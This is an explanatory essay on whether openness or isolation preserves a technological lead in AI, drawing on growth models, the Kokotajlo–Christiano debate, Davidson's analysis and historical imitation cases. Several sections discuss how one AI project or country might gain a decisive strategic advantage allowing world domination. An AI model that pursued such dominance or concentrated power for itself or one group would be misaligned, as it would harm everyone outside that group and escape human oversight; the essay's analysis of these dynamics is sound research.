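# Trade, secrecy and technology leakage: does openness or isolation better preserve an AI lead?

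## Why trade can erode a technological lead

A company or country with a technological lead grows faster when it sells its products, buys machinery and hires from outside, because it earns money and picks up other people's ideas. But each of these dealings also lets outsiders see a little of how its technology works. If it withdraws to keep that knowledge inside, it has less revenue, fewer suppliers and fewer outside ideas to build on. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) face this choice, and so do the governments of the countries where they work.

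Leakage occurs when rivals gain technical knowledge that the leader did not intend to share or was not fully paid for. The secrecy cost of integration is the part of a lead lost because trade, hiring and purchasing expose knowledge. Isolation means cutting trade, hiring or access to keep knowledge inside, and it can be partial, as when a country sells only to allies. Hoarding is narrower than isolation. It means using an innovation only in-house instead of selling or publishing it, and a firm can hoard one invention while trading freely in the rest.

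### Measuring a lead

A technological lead has three common measures. The clock-time lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The capability ratio is the leader's technology level divided by the follower's at the same moment. The stock of private ideas is what the leader knows and the follower does not. These measures can move in opposite directions. To see how, suppose that ideas can be counted, the follower knows nothing the leader doesn't, and the follower learns at a steady pace.

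| | At the start | Later, case A | Later, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's ideas | 20 | 90 | 180 |
| Follower's ideas | 10 | 60 | 60 |
| Follower's gain per year | 5 | 30 | 120 |
| Clock-time lead | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Capability ratio | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Private ideas | 10 | 30 | 120 |

In case A, the leader has three times as many private ideas as before, but its lead has shrunk both as a ratio and in clock time. In case B, the ratio has grown, but the clock-time lead has halved because the follower now learns much faster.

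Which measure of a lead matters depends on what the leader wants to do with it. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the same reasoning implies that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough. This is an argument from historical analogy, and the later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* calls it a plausible conjecture that the required lead shrinks in proportion to the speed of progress. If that holds, a leader in a fast-moving field may not be weaker when its lead shrinks in clock time.

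The clock-time lead also depends on whether the leader keeps advancing. In the simple model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower's speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the gap to the leader, and *δG* is the contribution from diffusion, the spread of the leader's knowledge. While the leader advances and the follower keeps pace, the gap stays constant and the follower reaches the leader's present level after a time *G*/(*a* + *δG*). If the leader halts, the gap shrinks and leaves less to copy, so the follower slows as it catches up.

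The extra time the follower needs to catch up after a halt therefore indicates how much of its progress came from diffusion. If catching up takes 12 months, a lead of 4, 6 or 8 months implies that diffusion supplied 94, 80 or 58 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. Nobody has measured these shares. They are calculated from assumed times, and raising the assumed lead from 6 to 8 months lowers the share from 80 to 58 percent.

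### Why knowledge gets out

Many people can use the same piece of knowledge at once, which makes it "nonrival." *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) builds a theory of economic growth on this fact. It also describes technology as "partially excludable," meaning that owners can only partly prevent others from using it, whether by law or by technical means such as encryption.

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk drive. To build a second factory, the firm needs more workers and machines, but it can reuse the drawings. A rival that obtains the drawings can use them too. The fixed design cost is also the basis of the case for trade, because a larger market spreads that cost over more sales. In Romer's model, larger markets lead to more research and faster growth.

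A leader would find it hard to sell the knowledge itself at a good price, for reasons Arrow (1962) explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Any single buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Buyers also cannot tell what the information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Without legal protection, the alternative is to keep the information secret and use it in-house. That may bring in little, because the owner may not be the one best placed to exploit the discovery. Productive use of the information is also "bound to reveal it, at least in part."

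Sometimes rivals can benefit just from learning that something works. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. An inventor who then examines chemically related metals is already using the discovery, though no document has changed hands. Tom Davidson gives a recent example from AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improves its answers by computing for longer before it responds, it published a graph of performance against the computing power used. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce.

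Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people have that documents and products do not fully convey, slows this leakage. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows physicists who were trying to repeat Russian measurements of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western laboratories succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about 20 years after the Russians. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them. The case shows that a published result can take years to reproduce, though a single laboratory measurement is no guide to how long it takes to copy a product.

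Tacit knowledge also leaks differently from a design, because it can't be photocopied. An employer can lose a skill when somebody leaves, but Romer points out that a skilled person can be in only one place at a time, and that teaching the skill to a second person costs as much as teaching it to the first.

### What patents, secrecy and speed protect

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the invention. It therefore legally restricts use of the knowledge without keeping it secret. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) note in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that competitors can get around many patents, and that others protect little because the courts demand so much proof of validity or infringement.

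Secrecy keeps knowledge in, but it does not protect against a rival that makes the same invention independently. A patent still works in that case, as *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out. Speed can protect a leader even if competitors learn everything, because they may still arrive late, after the leader has had longer to lower its costs through experience. Levin and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that aircraft and semiconductor firms relied mainly on this kind of head start.

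The best evidence on how firms protect their innovations comes from surveys. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) uses 1994 survey responses from 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. Laboratory managers estimated the share of their recent innovations for which each method, such as patents or secrecy, had protected the firm's advantage. In most industries, secrecy and lead time ranked highest and patents ranked lowest.

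Firms commonly relied most on secrecy to protect new processes, including in chemicals and semiconductors, whereas makers of computers, cars and communications equipment relied chiefly on being early to protect new products. This makes sense because a firm can keep a process inside its factory but has to release a product to customers. A firm may also keep a product secret until launch, then depend on patents or its head start. The survey counted innovations without weighting them by value, so a method that protects one invention in ten may still protect most of the profit.

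When customers can reach an AI model only over the internet, its answers leave the firm as a product would, but its training method stays inside like a production process. The developer can also delay releasing the model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms that see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rivals can respond, but the firm earns no profit from the new capabilities during that time.

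### The channels

The table lists the main ways a leader's knowledge reaches others. Reverse engineering means examining a product to work out how it is designed or made. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

| Channel | Who learns | What they learn | What they still lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goods sold | Customers, and rivals that buy a copy | The design, through reverse engineering | The production process and the skill to run it |
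| Equipment bought | Suppliers | What the buyer needs, in what quantity and to what specification | How the buyer puts it to use |
| Production abroad | Workers, managers and contractors in the host country | The working process, including some tacit knowledge | The research behind it and the plans for the next version |
| Access to a hosted AI model | Anyone with an account | Its answers, which can serve as training data for another model (distillation) | The model weights and the original training method |
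| People | The new employer | Skills, and a sense of which approaches failed | The old employer's equipment, data and remaining staff |
| Publication | Everybody | Methods, or just the fact that something works | Practice, and often computing power |
| Theft | The thief's employer or government | Designs, code or even model weights | The skill to improve on what they took |

The last column shows why leakage usually shortens a lead rather than ending it at once. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator can have an effective monopoly for a while even if no law prevents copying. He adds that if every developer had the same algorithms, the remaining differences would come mainly from computing power and data. A leader with far more of both can leak more and still stay ahead.

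The channels also affect one another. Many AI researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publishing builds their reputation. Bostrom counts this preference as a selfish reason for a company to stay open. A laboratory that stops publishing closes one channel but may find it harder to recruit, and some of the researchers it fails to attract will work for its competitors.

### How the question arose for AI

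The philosopher Nick Bostrom posed the best-known version of this question in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. A leader could have this advantage and never try to dominate. The book started a long argument about whether one AI project, or one country, could get that far ahead while everyone else was learning from it.

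One view is that a project can get ahead by keeping its innovations private. Kokotajlo imagines many projects, each able to use all public innovations plus its own private ones. The project with the most private innovations leads every other project, even though the rest of the world combined discovers more. Investors, a parent company or a government could support such a project for perhaps five years without sales, and its lead would grow as long as leaks and spying stayed rare.

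The opposing view is that trade helps a project compete, because sales fund further research and a project that refuses to sell falls behind those that do. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this objection with Kokotajlo. In the discussion of KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano had already written that there was little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless change was very rapid.

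Trade might even widen a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies in which wide use of AI yields experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. Both effects can make an early lead compound. But in a summary of the paper, Sytsma reports that only 82 of 4,000 simulation runs reached lasting dominance without AI also speeding up its own development.

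A third view is that the answer depends on coordination. Davidson, who gives the fullest argument for this view, uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI and robots that can take over both mental and physical work. An economy with AGI could turn output into more labor and labor into more output, so its growth rate would rise as it grew. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the gap widens until the leader produces nearly everything.

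Countries that trade with each other grow as one bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if everyone had AGI at the same time, the rest of the world could outgrow it by trading among themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or alliance would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks an AI lead could bring the United States to that share, and that the United States and its allies together already exceed it.

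Davidson finds fairly convincing the objection that trade would leak technology abroad. AGI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside any one country. For instance, American AI might direct German workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots, and the robots and the experience of making them would then be in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own firms were competing to make. Blocking them would lower national income in the short run but raise the country's share of future world output.

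Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Davidson calls the analysis speculative, and the conclusion depends on what he is least sure of, how fast technology would spread after AGI. A single company would find it easier than a country to make only the trades that helped it keep its lead, but it would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then enough factories and machines to outproduce everyone else before the monopoly ended.

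## Models of how a lead grows or shrinks

Whether a leader gains by withdrawing depends on how fast it can advance alone and how fast others can catch up. Simple models help because their builders must state both speeds.

### Hoarding private ideas

Kokotajlo built his 2019 model to answer a common objection, that no single project could get far ahead because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, every project can use all public innovations as well as its own, so two projects differ only in the innovations they keep to themselves.

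Suppose a leader makes 12 innovations a year, ten rivals make 10 each, and everyone keeps half of their innovations secret. After a year there are 56 public innovations, so the leader can use 62 and each rival can use 61. The rivals together made 100 innovations to the leader's 12, but the leader is still ahead of each rival, and the gap grows by one innovation a year.

A project with more innovations would probably discover new ones faster, which would widen its lead. But it would also lose some of that lead as innovations escape through leaks, spies and sales. Kokotajlo argued that leaks and successful spying depend mostly on people and institutions, so they would not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bomb, and still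 needed four more years to make its own. He saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in a future like the industrial revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

The model's obvious weak point is that rivals could pool their hoards. If the ten rivals in the illustration did so, each could use 106 innovations against the leader's 62. Kokotajlo doubted that they would manage it. He thought AI progress came largely from rare, talented people talking face to face, which is harder to pool than goods. The rivals would also have to keep their shared discoveries from the leader, and a coalition of many organizations could leak from any of them. He expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength.

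Christiano disagreed on both counts. He thought AI progress came mainly from computing power, energy, data and other software, and he expected a coalition to look much like the existing world economy. Firms would only need to keep selling to one another, without agreeing to share anything.

### Buying ideas and paying for inputs

In Kokotajlo's model, a private innovation is useful only to the project that made it. Christiano objected that firms constantly pay to use each other's private innovations. For example, a chip designer doesn't publish its designs, but anyone can buy the chips. If the ten rivals sold each other access to all their innovations, each would benefit from 106 innovations without giving up a secret, while a leader that neither bought nor sold would still have 62.

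Kokotajlo replied that a leader could buy without selling for as long as it had money. Christiano answered that sales fund further inventions, so a project that refuses to sell falls behind, above all in computing power. This would be true even if every innovation were public, since the project would still need machines and materials from the rest of the economy.

Kokotajlo accepted this for the long run, but thought a few years might be enough. He pointed out in 2019 that the AI laboratory DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company. Militaries routinely hoard technology. He thought a project that seemed close to human-level AI would have no trouble finding investors or a government to pay for it. Christiano did not think the AI laboratories of 2019 were a good guide. He argued that they traded little because they made little that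 anyone wanted to buy, and that once they had valuable technology, those that traded would advance far faster than those that kept it in-house.

Much of this disagreement depends on how fast everyone else grows while the leader relies on its backers' money. Suppose a backer can initially match the budget of a rival that trades, but the backer's own budget then stays the same. After three years, the backer can pay for 58 percent of the rival's budget if that budget grows by 20 percent a year, but only an eighth if it doubles every year. Kokotajlo himself raised the possibility that in an economy transformed by AI, the investors who could fund the leading project in one year would be relative paupers three years later. Neither he nor Christiano estimated how fast that economy would grow.

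Christiano also asked why a project with such productive technology would need to hoard it, when it could take over the world by selling its products. Kokotajlo thought such a firm would attract too much attention, and that somebody would eventually nationalize, tax or copy it.

They disagreed less about countries than about companies. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress sped up. This fits his argument about inputs, because a large country already contains many of the suppliers and customers that a company has to find outside. He also granted that the case for selling has to allow for leaks and spying, but he thought protection from spying was rarely worth the trade a firm would lose by seeking it.

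### Ideas and clock time

Kokotajlo later gave up his original argument because of a mistake that none of its critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time.

He explains this with two identical cars that accelerate along the same ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car reaches every point three seconds after the first. Similarly, if every project keeps all its ideas secret and progresses at a speed proportional to the ideas it has, the leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing while its lead in clock time stays the same.

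However, projects don't keep all their ideas secret. Kokotajlo considers a leader that finds only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90 percent from public discoveries. This is like a race between two cars in which most of the front car's acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both equally. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks dramatically.

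To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the leader is 30 ideas ahead and its nearest rival learns 10 a year, so the lead is three years. Progress then becomes ten times faster. The leader gains 1,000 ideas, of which 900 are public and 100 its own. The rival gains the same 900 and finds 80 of its own. The leader is now 50 ideas ahead, but the rival learns about 100 a year and can reach the leader's current level in six months. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would have to be 300 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo compares this to turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the 20th century.

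The correction makes the leader's share of total progress very important. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage, though he did not calculate that threshold. The leader's share also limits what hoarding can achieve, because secrecy can only slow the part of a rival's progress that comes from the leader. If other people make nearly all public discoveries, those discoveries will keep reaching rivals after the leader stops publishing.

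The correction is less damaging if power depends on ideas rather than time, as a reader suggested in the discussion of the review. Kokotajlo replied that this might be right and that it might be the basis for a better model. He still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI research. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads measured in clock time, but thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods of rapid change.

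### Exclusive goods and wages

Economists had studied a similar problem decades earlier, with countries in place of AI projects. The starting point is Krugman's *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income* (1979), in which one country, the leader, invents all new goods. At first only the leader's workers can make them. After a delay, the follower learns how and takes over production because its wages are lower.

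In the model, the total number of goods grows at the innovation rate *i*. Each year the follower learns to make a fraction *t*, the transfer rate, of the goods that only the leader could make before. A new good therefore stays exclusive to the leader for 1/*t* years on average, as the lecture slides *The Krugman model with product innovation* point out.

Suppose that there are *E* exclusive goods and *S* shared ones. The follower learns *tE* goods a year, so the number of shared goods grows at the rate *tE*/*S*. The mix of goods is stable only when shared goods grow as fast as the total, which means that *tE*/*S* = *i*, and so

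*E*/*S* = *i*/*t*.

If the ratio of the leader's exclusive goods to shared goods is above this level, the follower has more to copy, and shared goods grow faster than the total until the ratio falls back. The number of exclusive goods grows forever, even though the ratio does not.

If the number of goods grows by 5 percent a year and the follower learns to make 10 percent of the leader's exclusive goods each year, the ratio of exclusive to shared goods is 0.5, so a third of all goods are exclusive to the leader. If the transfer rate halves, the ratio doubles to 1. If innovation halves as well, the ratio returns to 0.5. In this model, secrecy increases the share of goods exclusive to the leader only if it reduces transfer by a larger proportion than it reduces innovation.

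Krugman's model also produces the effect that Kokotajlo found. The follower takes ln(1 + *i*/*t*)/*i* years to learn to make as many goods as the leader can make today. With the numbers above, that is about 8.1 years. If innovation becomes ten times faster and the transfer rate stays the same, the ratio of exclusive to shared goods rises from 0.5 to 5, but the lead in time falls to 3.6 years.

Exclusive goods raise the leader's wages, because anyone who wants them has to buy the labor of its workers. Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Technology and Trade*, give the formula for wages at any moment. With the long-run ratio of goods put in, it becomes

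leader's wage / follower's wage = (*i*/*t* × follower's workers / leader's workers)^(1/σ),

where σ measures how readily buyers switch from one good to another when prices change. The formula applies only while it gives the leader the higher wage, since otherwise the follower would have no cost advantage in the older goods. If the follower has four times as many workers and σ is 2, the rates in the first illustration give the leader a wage 1.4 times the follower's. Halving the transfer rate raises this to 2 times.

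Grossman and Helpman report a result by Helpman that the leading country gains from faster technology transfer, at least if transfer is slow to begin with, even though its wage falls relative to the follower's. It gains because cheaper labor makes some of the goods it buys, and its own workers can concentrate on newer ones. A country that cares about its people's living standards may therefore want more leakage than one that cares about its lead. The leader's wage premium also depends on continued trade, because the follower has to be able to buy the new goods. Krugman's model supports keeping methods secret while selling the products, but not cutting off sales.

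Krugman assumed the rates of invention and copying. Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, let firms choose how much to spend on each. An inventor's profits end when somebody copies its product, so investors add the risk of copying to the return they require. If the interest rate is 5 percent and followers copy 10 percent of exclusive products a year, an inventing firm's profits and its gain in value must together come to 15 percent of its worth each year. Copying also takes labor, but less with practice. In this model, a follower that has copied twice as many products needs half as much labor to copy the next one. An early leak can therefore do lasting damage, because copying one product makes later ones easier to copy.

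Some of Krugman's conclusions change once firms respond in this way. In his model, a larger labor force in the leading country lowers its relative wage. Grossman and Helpman found that it raises the relative wage, because the size of the labor force also changes how fast firms invent and copy. A government that restricts technology transfer may therefore also change the rate of innovation.

### Catching up with a moving leader

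Krugman counts goods, but a capability ratio is easier to study if each side has a single technology level. Nelson and Phelps (1966) took this approach in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They wanted to explain why education matters for growth, and they noticed that better-educated American farmers adopted new methods earlier. They compared the technology in use with the level it would reach if new methods spread instantly.

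In the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models, the methods in use trail the best available methods by a fixed number of years. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new methods sooner when there is more to gain from them. In their other model, the methods in use improve in proportion to the gap between them and the best methods, at a speed that depends on education. If the best methods stop improving, the gap gradually disappears. If they keep improving, a gap remains, and faster improvement makes it larger. Nelson and Phelps called both models "excessively simple."

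Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, adapted the idea to a leading country and a follower that also innovates for itself. The leader's level *T* grows at the rate *g*. The follower's level *A* changes each year by

*rA* + *c*(*T* − *A*).

Here *r* is the growth the follower would achieve from its own innovation alone, and *c* is the speed at which it picks up what the leader knows. Dividing by *A* shows that the follower's growth rate is *r* + *c*(*T*/*A* − 1). When the leader is far ahead, there is a lot to learn and the follower grows faster than the leader. When the gap is small, the follower grows more slowly. The ratio settles where both grow at the rate *g*:

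*r* + *c*(*T*/*A* − 1) = *g*, so *T*/*A* = 1 + (*g* − *r*)/*c*.

The lead in years follows from the ratio *T*/*A*. Once the follower also grows at the rate *g*, it multiplies its level by e^(*g* × years), so it reaches the leader's current level after ln(*T*/*A*)/*g* years. These formulas assume that *g* is larger than *r*. If the follower innovated faster than the leader, it would eventually overtake it and become the leader.

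The other models are special cases of this one. If *c* is zero and the leader and follower have the same growth rate, the ratio and the clock-time lead stay fixed, as with Kokotajlo's two cars. If *c* is zero and the leader grows faster, its lead grows indefinitely. Public discoveries that both sides can use add the same amount to *g* and *r*, so the ratio doesn't change, but the clock-time lead shrinks because both sides progress faster.

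### When isolation widens the lead

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, and the rates are per year. With trade, the leader's technology grows at a rate of 0.5, which multiplies it by about 1.65 in a year. Isolation halves the speed *c* at which the follower learns from the leader, and it also slows the leader's growth by a different amount in each row.

| | *g* | *r* | *c* | Capability ratio | Clock-time lead |
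| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.4 months |
| Isolation, small cost to the leader | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.0 months |
| Isolation, medium cost | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 months |
| Isolation, large cost | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 3.3 months |
| Isolation, medium cost, follower also slows | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 7.9 months |

Isolation raises the capability ratio only if it raises (*g* − *r*)/*c*. The leader's margin over the follower's independent growth, *g* − *r*, matters more than the leader's own growth rate. In the example the margin is 0.2, so halving *c* helps as long as the leader keeps more than half of that margin, which means growing faster than 0.40. If the margin were only 0.05, halving *c* would help only if the leader's growth rate fell by less than 0.025. Isolation is therefore more likely to help a leader that innovates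 much faster than its rivals than one that is only slightly faster.

The ratio and the clock-time lead break even at different growth rates. If the leader grows at 0.40 under isolation, the ratio is the same as under trade, but the clock-time lead lengthens from 4.4 to 5.5 months because both sides advance more slowly. If the leader's growth is between about 0.37 and 0.40, its clock-time lead is still longer than under trade, but the ratio is smaller. Below about 0.37, the clock-time lead is shorter too.

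If the follower's own innovation doesn't change, the leader can give up a fraction of its growth equal to the proportion by which isolation cuts *c*, multiplied by the share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader. In the example with trade, that share is 40 percent, because the follower grows at 0.5 and could manage 0.3 alone. Halving *c* is then worth up to 20 percent of the leader's growth, a drop from 0.5 to 0.40. With the shares of 94, 80 and 58 percent calculated from *Agreements Have a Clock*, the same cut would justify giving up 47, 40 and 29 percent. Those shares came from assumed times, but they show that the leader can give up more growth when the follower mainly copies than when it mainly invents.

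The follower's response can matter as much as the leader's own losses. If the follower depended on the leader for equipment, isolation would slow its research too, as in the last row of the table. But a follower that has lost access might instead spend more on its own research. If *r* rose to 0.35 while the leader's growth fell to 0.40, the ratio would be 1.1 and the clock-time lead 2.9 months, both worse for the leader than under trade.

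Isolation also takes time to work. Acemoglu (2007), in *Advanced Growth Lecture 8*, writes the same kind of catch-up model in terms of the follower's level as a fraction of the frontier. The gap between that fraction and its long-run value shrinks at the rate *c* + *g* − *r*. In the small-cost case this is 0.65 per year, so half of the eventual change takes about 13 months. Isolation hurts the leader from the day it stops trading, and if its backers can support the policy for only a year, it gets less than half of the eventual benefit.

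### Followers that fall too far behind

In the model so far, a follower learns more from the leader the further behind it is. This may be wrong for a follower that lacks the skills or equipment to use the most advanced methods. Benhabib and Spiegel therefore also tried a version in which a very large gap slows learning. The follower's growth rate becomes *r* + *c*(1 − *A*/*T*), so learning from the leader never adds more than *c*, however large the gap.

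The ratio now settles at *c*/(*c* − (*g* − *r*)), provided that *c* is larger than *g* − *r*. With the trade numbers this gives 1.25, close to the earlier 1.2. The break-even rule is the same, since the ratio still rises only when (*g* − *r*)/*c* does. But the two models give very different results under strong secrecy. If isolation cut *c* from 1 to 0.1 and the leader kept its full margin of 0.2, the leader's level would settle at 3 times the follower's in the original model, while in this version the ratio would grow without limit.

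Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the better fit came from the version in which followers can be left behind. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with productivity growth in the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only four countries were still below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

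These results give an AI leader little reason to expect to pull away from its rivals. The countries that fell behind lacked basic schooling, while a rival AI laboratory has skilled researchers who can understand whatever they obtain. A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect if a follower knew a method but couldn't run it, though the study did not test this.

Being behind has an advantage for followers that can keep learning. *14.452 Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, 2024) describes a model in which spending on new technology brings a larger return the further a country is from the frontier. Barriers that make adoption more expensive keep a country at a permanently lower level, but it eventually grows as fast as the others. In the simplest case, where the return is proportional to the distance, doubling the cost of adoption halves the country's level relative to the frontier.

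In another version of Acemoglu's model, world growth comes from the investments of all countries, and higher adoption costs in any one of them slow growth everywhere. The leader's own growth rate then depends partly on how freely technology reaches its rivals, which weakens the case for putting up barriers.

### Changing rates and third parties

The catch-up model treats *g*, *r* and *c* as constants. That is hard to defend if AI begins to do AI research, because a higher technology level would then raise the leader's growth rate, and better AI might also help the follower copy. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson revisited whether copying would keep pace. Even without this feedback, a single value of *c* covers very different kinds of knowledge. A ban on foreign sales might stop rivals from taking products apart but do nothing about employees who leave, so it could cost the leader a lot of revenue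 while barely changing *c*.

The model also leaves out money and quantities. Two projects at the same technology level may have very different amounts of computing power, and an isolated leader with less revenue may have a better system but run fewer copies of it. The model can represent this loss only as a lower *g*, and it doesn't determine how much lower. The losses from isolation in the table are assumptions, so the table can't show whether a real leader should isolate itself.

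Modeling only the leader and one follower also favors isolation, because it leaves out the competitor in Christiano's objection, which keeps trading while the leader withdraws. Suppose the leader's technology level is 1.1 times that competitor's. If isolation cuts the leader's growth rate to 0.4 while the competitor's stays at 0.5, the competitor catches up in about 11 months, even if it learns nothing from the leader.

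## What customers, suppliers and host countries learn from traded goods

In the catch-up model, a large part of *c*, the speed at which a follower learns from the leader, comes from trade in physical goods. Customers can take a product apart, equipment makers find out what their buyers are planning, and people in the countries where a firm builds factories learn to run them.

### Taking a product apart

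A product contains most of the information needed to copy its design, but much less of what is needed to set up production. To reverse engineer it, engineers take apart a working example, measure, weigh and photograph every piece, analyze the materials, and draw up a design from these records. They then have to find or make the same materials, build the tools, train the workers and get a factory to turn out parts that consistently fit together.

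The Soviet Union famously succeeded in copying the B-29, the American bomber that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The United States never sold the plane to the Soviet Union and ignored a request for 120 of them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). But in 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East and a fourth crashed nearby. The Soviet government kept all four. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years.

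Tupolev's team took one plane apart, kept another on the ground for reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. According to *Piece By Piece*, a CBS News report on Smithsonian Institution research, the work involved measuring and photographing about 105,000 parts, producing 40,000 detailed drawings, and using 900 factories and research institutes.

Stalin wanted an exact copy, since a change to one part could force changes to others. Exact copying proved impossible even for the metal skin, because Soviet mills could not roll aluminum to American thicknesses. Engineers had to work out how strong each part needed to be and then choose a Soviet sheet that was slightly thicker or thinner. They kept the finished plane within 1 percent of its intended weight, which required understanding what the parts were for as well as how big they were.

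The team did not copy the engine, because Soviet factories already had a suitable one after years of building engines under license from the American company Wright. Earlier trade had therefore taught Soviet industry to make one of the most complex parts of the plane. The electronics were harder, because analog computers aimed the B-29's guns by remote control, and this system needed switches and other parts that no Soviet firm had ever made.

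The first Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, left the factory in February 1947 and flew that May, almost three years after the original first went into combat. It had some of the B-29's faults, including engine fires. The Soviet Union built about 850 Tu-4s.

The Soviet project to copy the B-29 had advantages that few copiers have. It had priority across Soviet industry, and its workers put in 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and could expect exile to Siberia if they failed. The B-29 was also a finished design that was no longer changing, and the copy, the Tu-4, was still useful several years later, when it carried out the first Soviet airdrop of an atomic bomb in 1951.

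Copying the bomber also made the Soviet aircraft industry more capable. Suppliers across the industry had to master new materials, instruments and production methods, which Air & Space Forces Magazine regards as more important than anything the Tu-4 did in service. Grossman and Helpman's model includes this effect, with each product copied making the next one easier to copy. In the catch-up model, both *c* and the follower's own rate of innovation, *r*, would rise.

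### What imitation costs ordinary firms

The economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published the first empirical study of imitation costs in 1981. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they gathered data on 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the northeastern United States. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating the other 14 would take. The study covered only legal imitation.

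On average, imitating a product cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. These costs include everything up to launch, such as research, prototypes, factory equipment and the start of manufacturing and marketing. An imitator that got a complete set of drawings free would still have to pay for much of this.

Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40 percent or above 90 percent of the innovator's. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to know-how the innovator had built up through long experience with related products and processes. Patents did not disclose this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it elsewhere.

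How long the innovator stays ahead also depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes five years to develop and three and a half to imitate. The innovator has the market to itself for three and a half years if the imitator starts on the day of the launch, but only a year and a half if the imitator starts two years earlier.

In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

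Together, the two studies suggest that rivals learn the details of an innovation sooner than they can copy it. The details reach them within a year or so, but copying still takes more than two-thirds of the innovator's time and nearly two-thirds of its money, so much of the work must come after rivals know what they are trying to make. If they start work only when the details reach them, keeping those details secret for another year adds about a year to the lead. That is valuable, but a lack of the right factories and experience may delay rivals for much longer, whether or not the design leaks.

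The 1985 result covers processes as well as products. This seems to conflict with the survey by Cohen and colleagues, in which firms relied on secrecy to protect their processes. Both findings can be right if a rival can learn how a process works without being able to run it well.

Patents often did little to slow imitators. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitating a product by a median of 11 percent. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15 percent. Rivals imitated 60 percent of the successful patented innovations within four years of their introduction.

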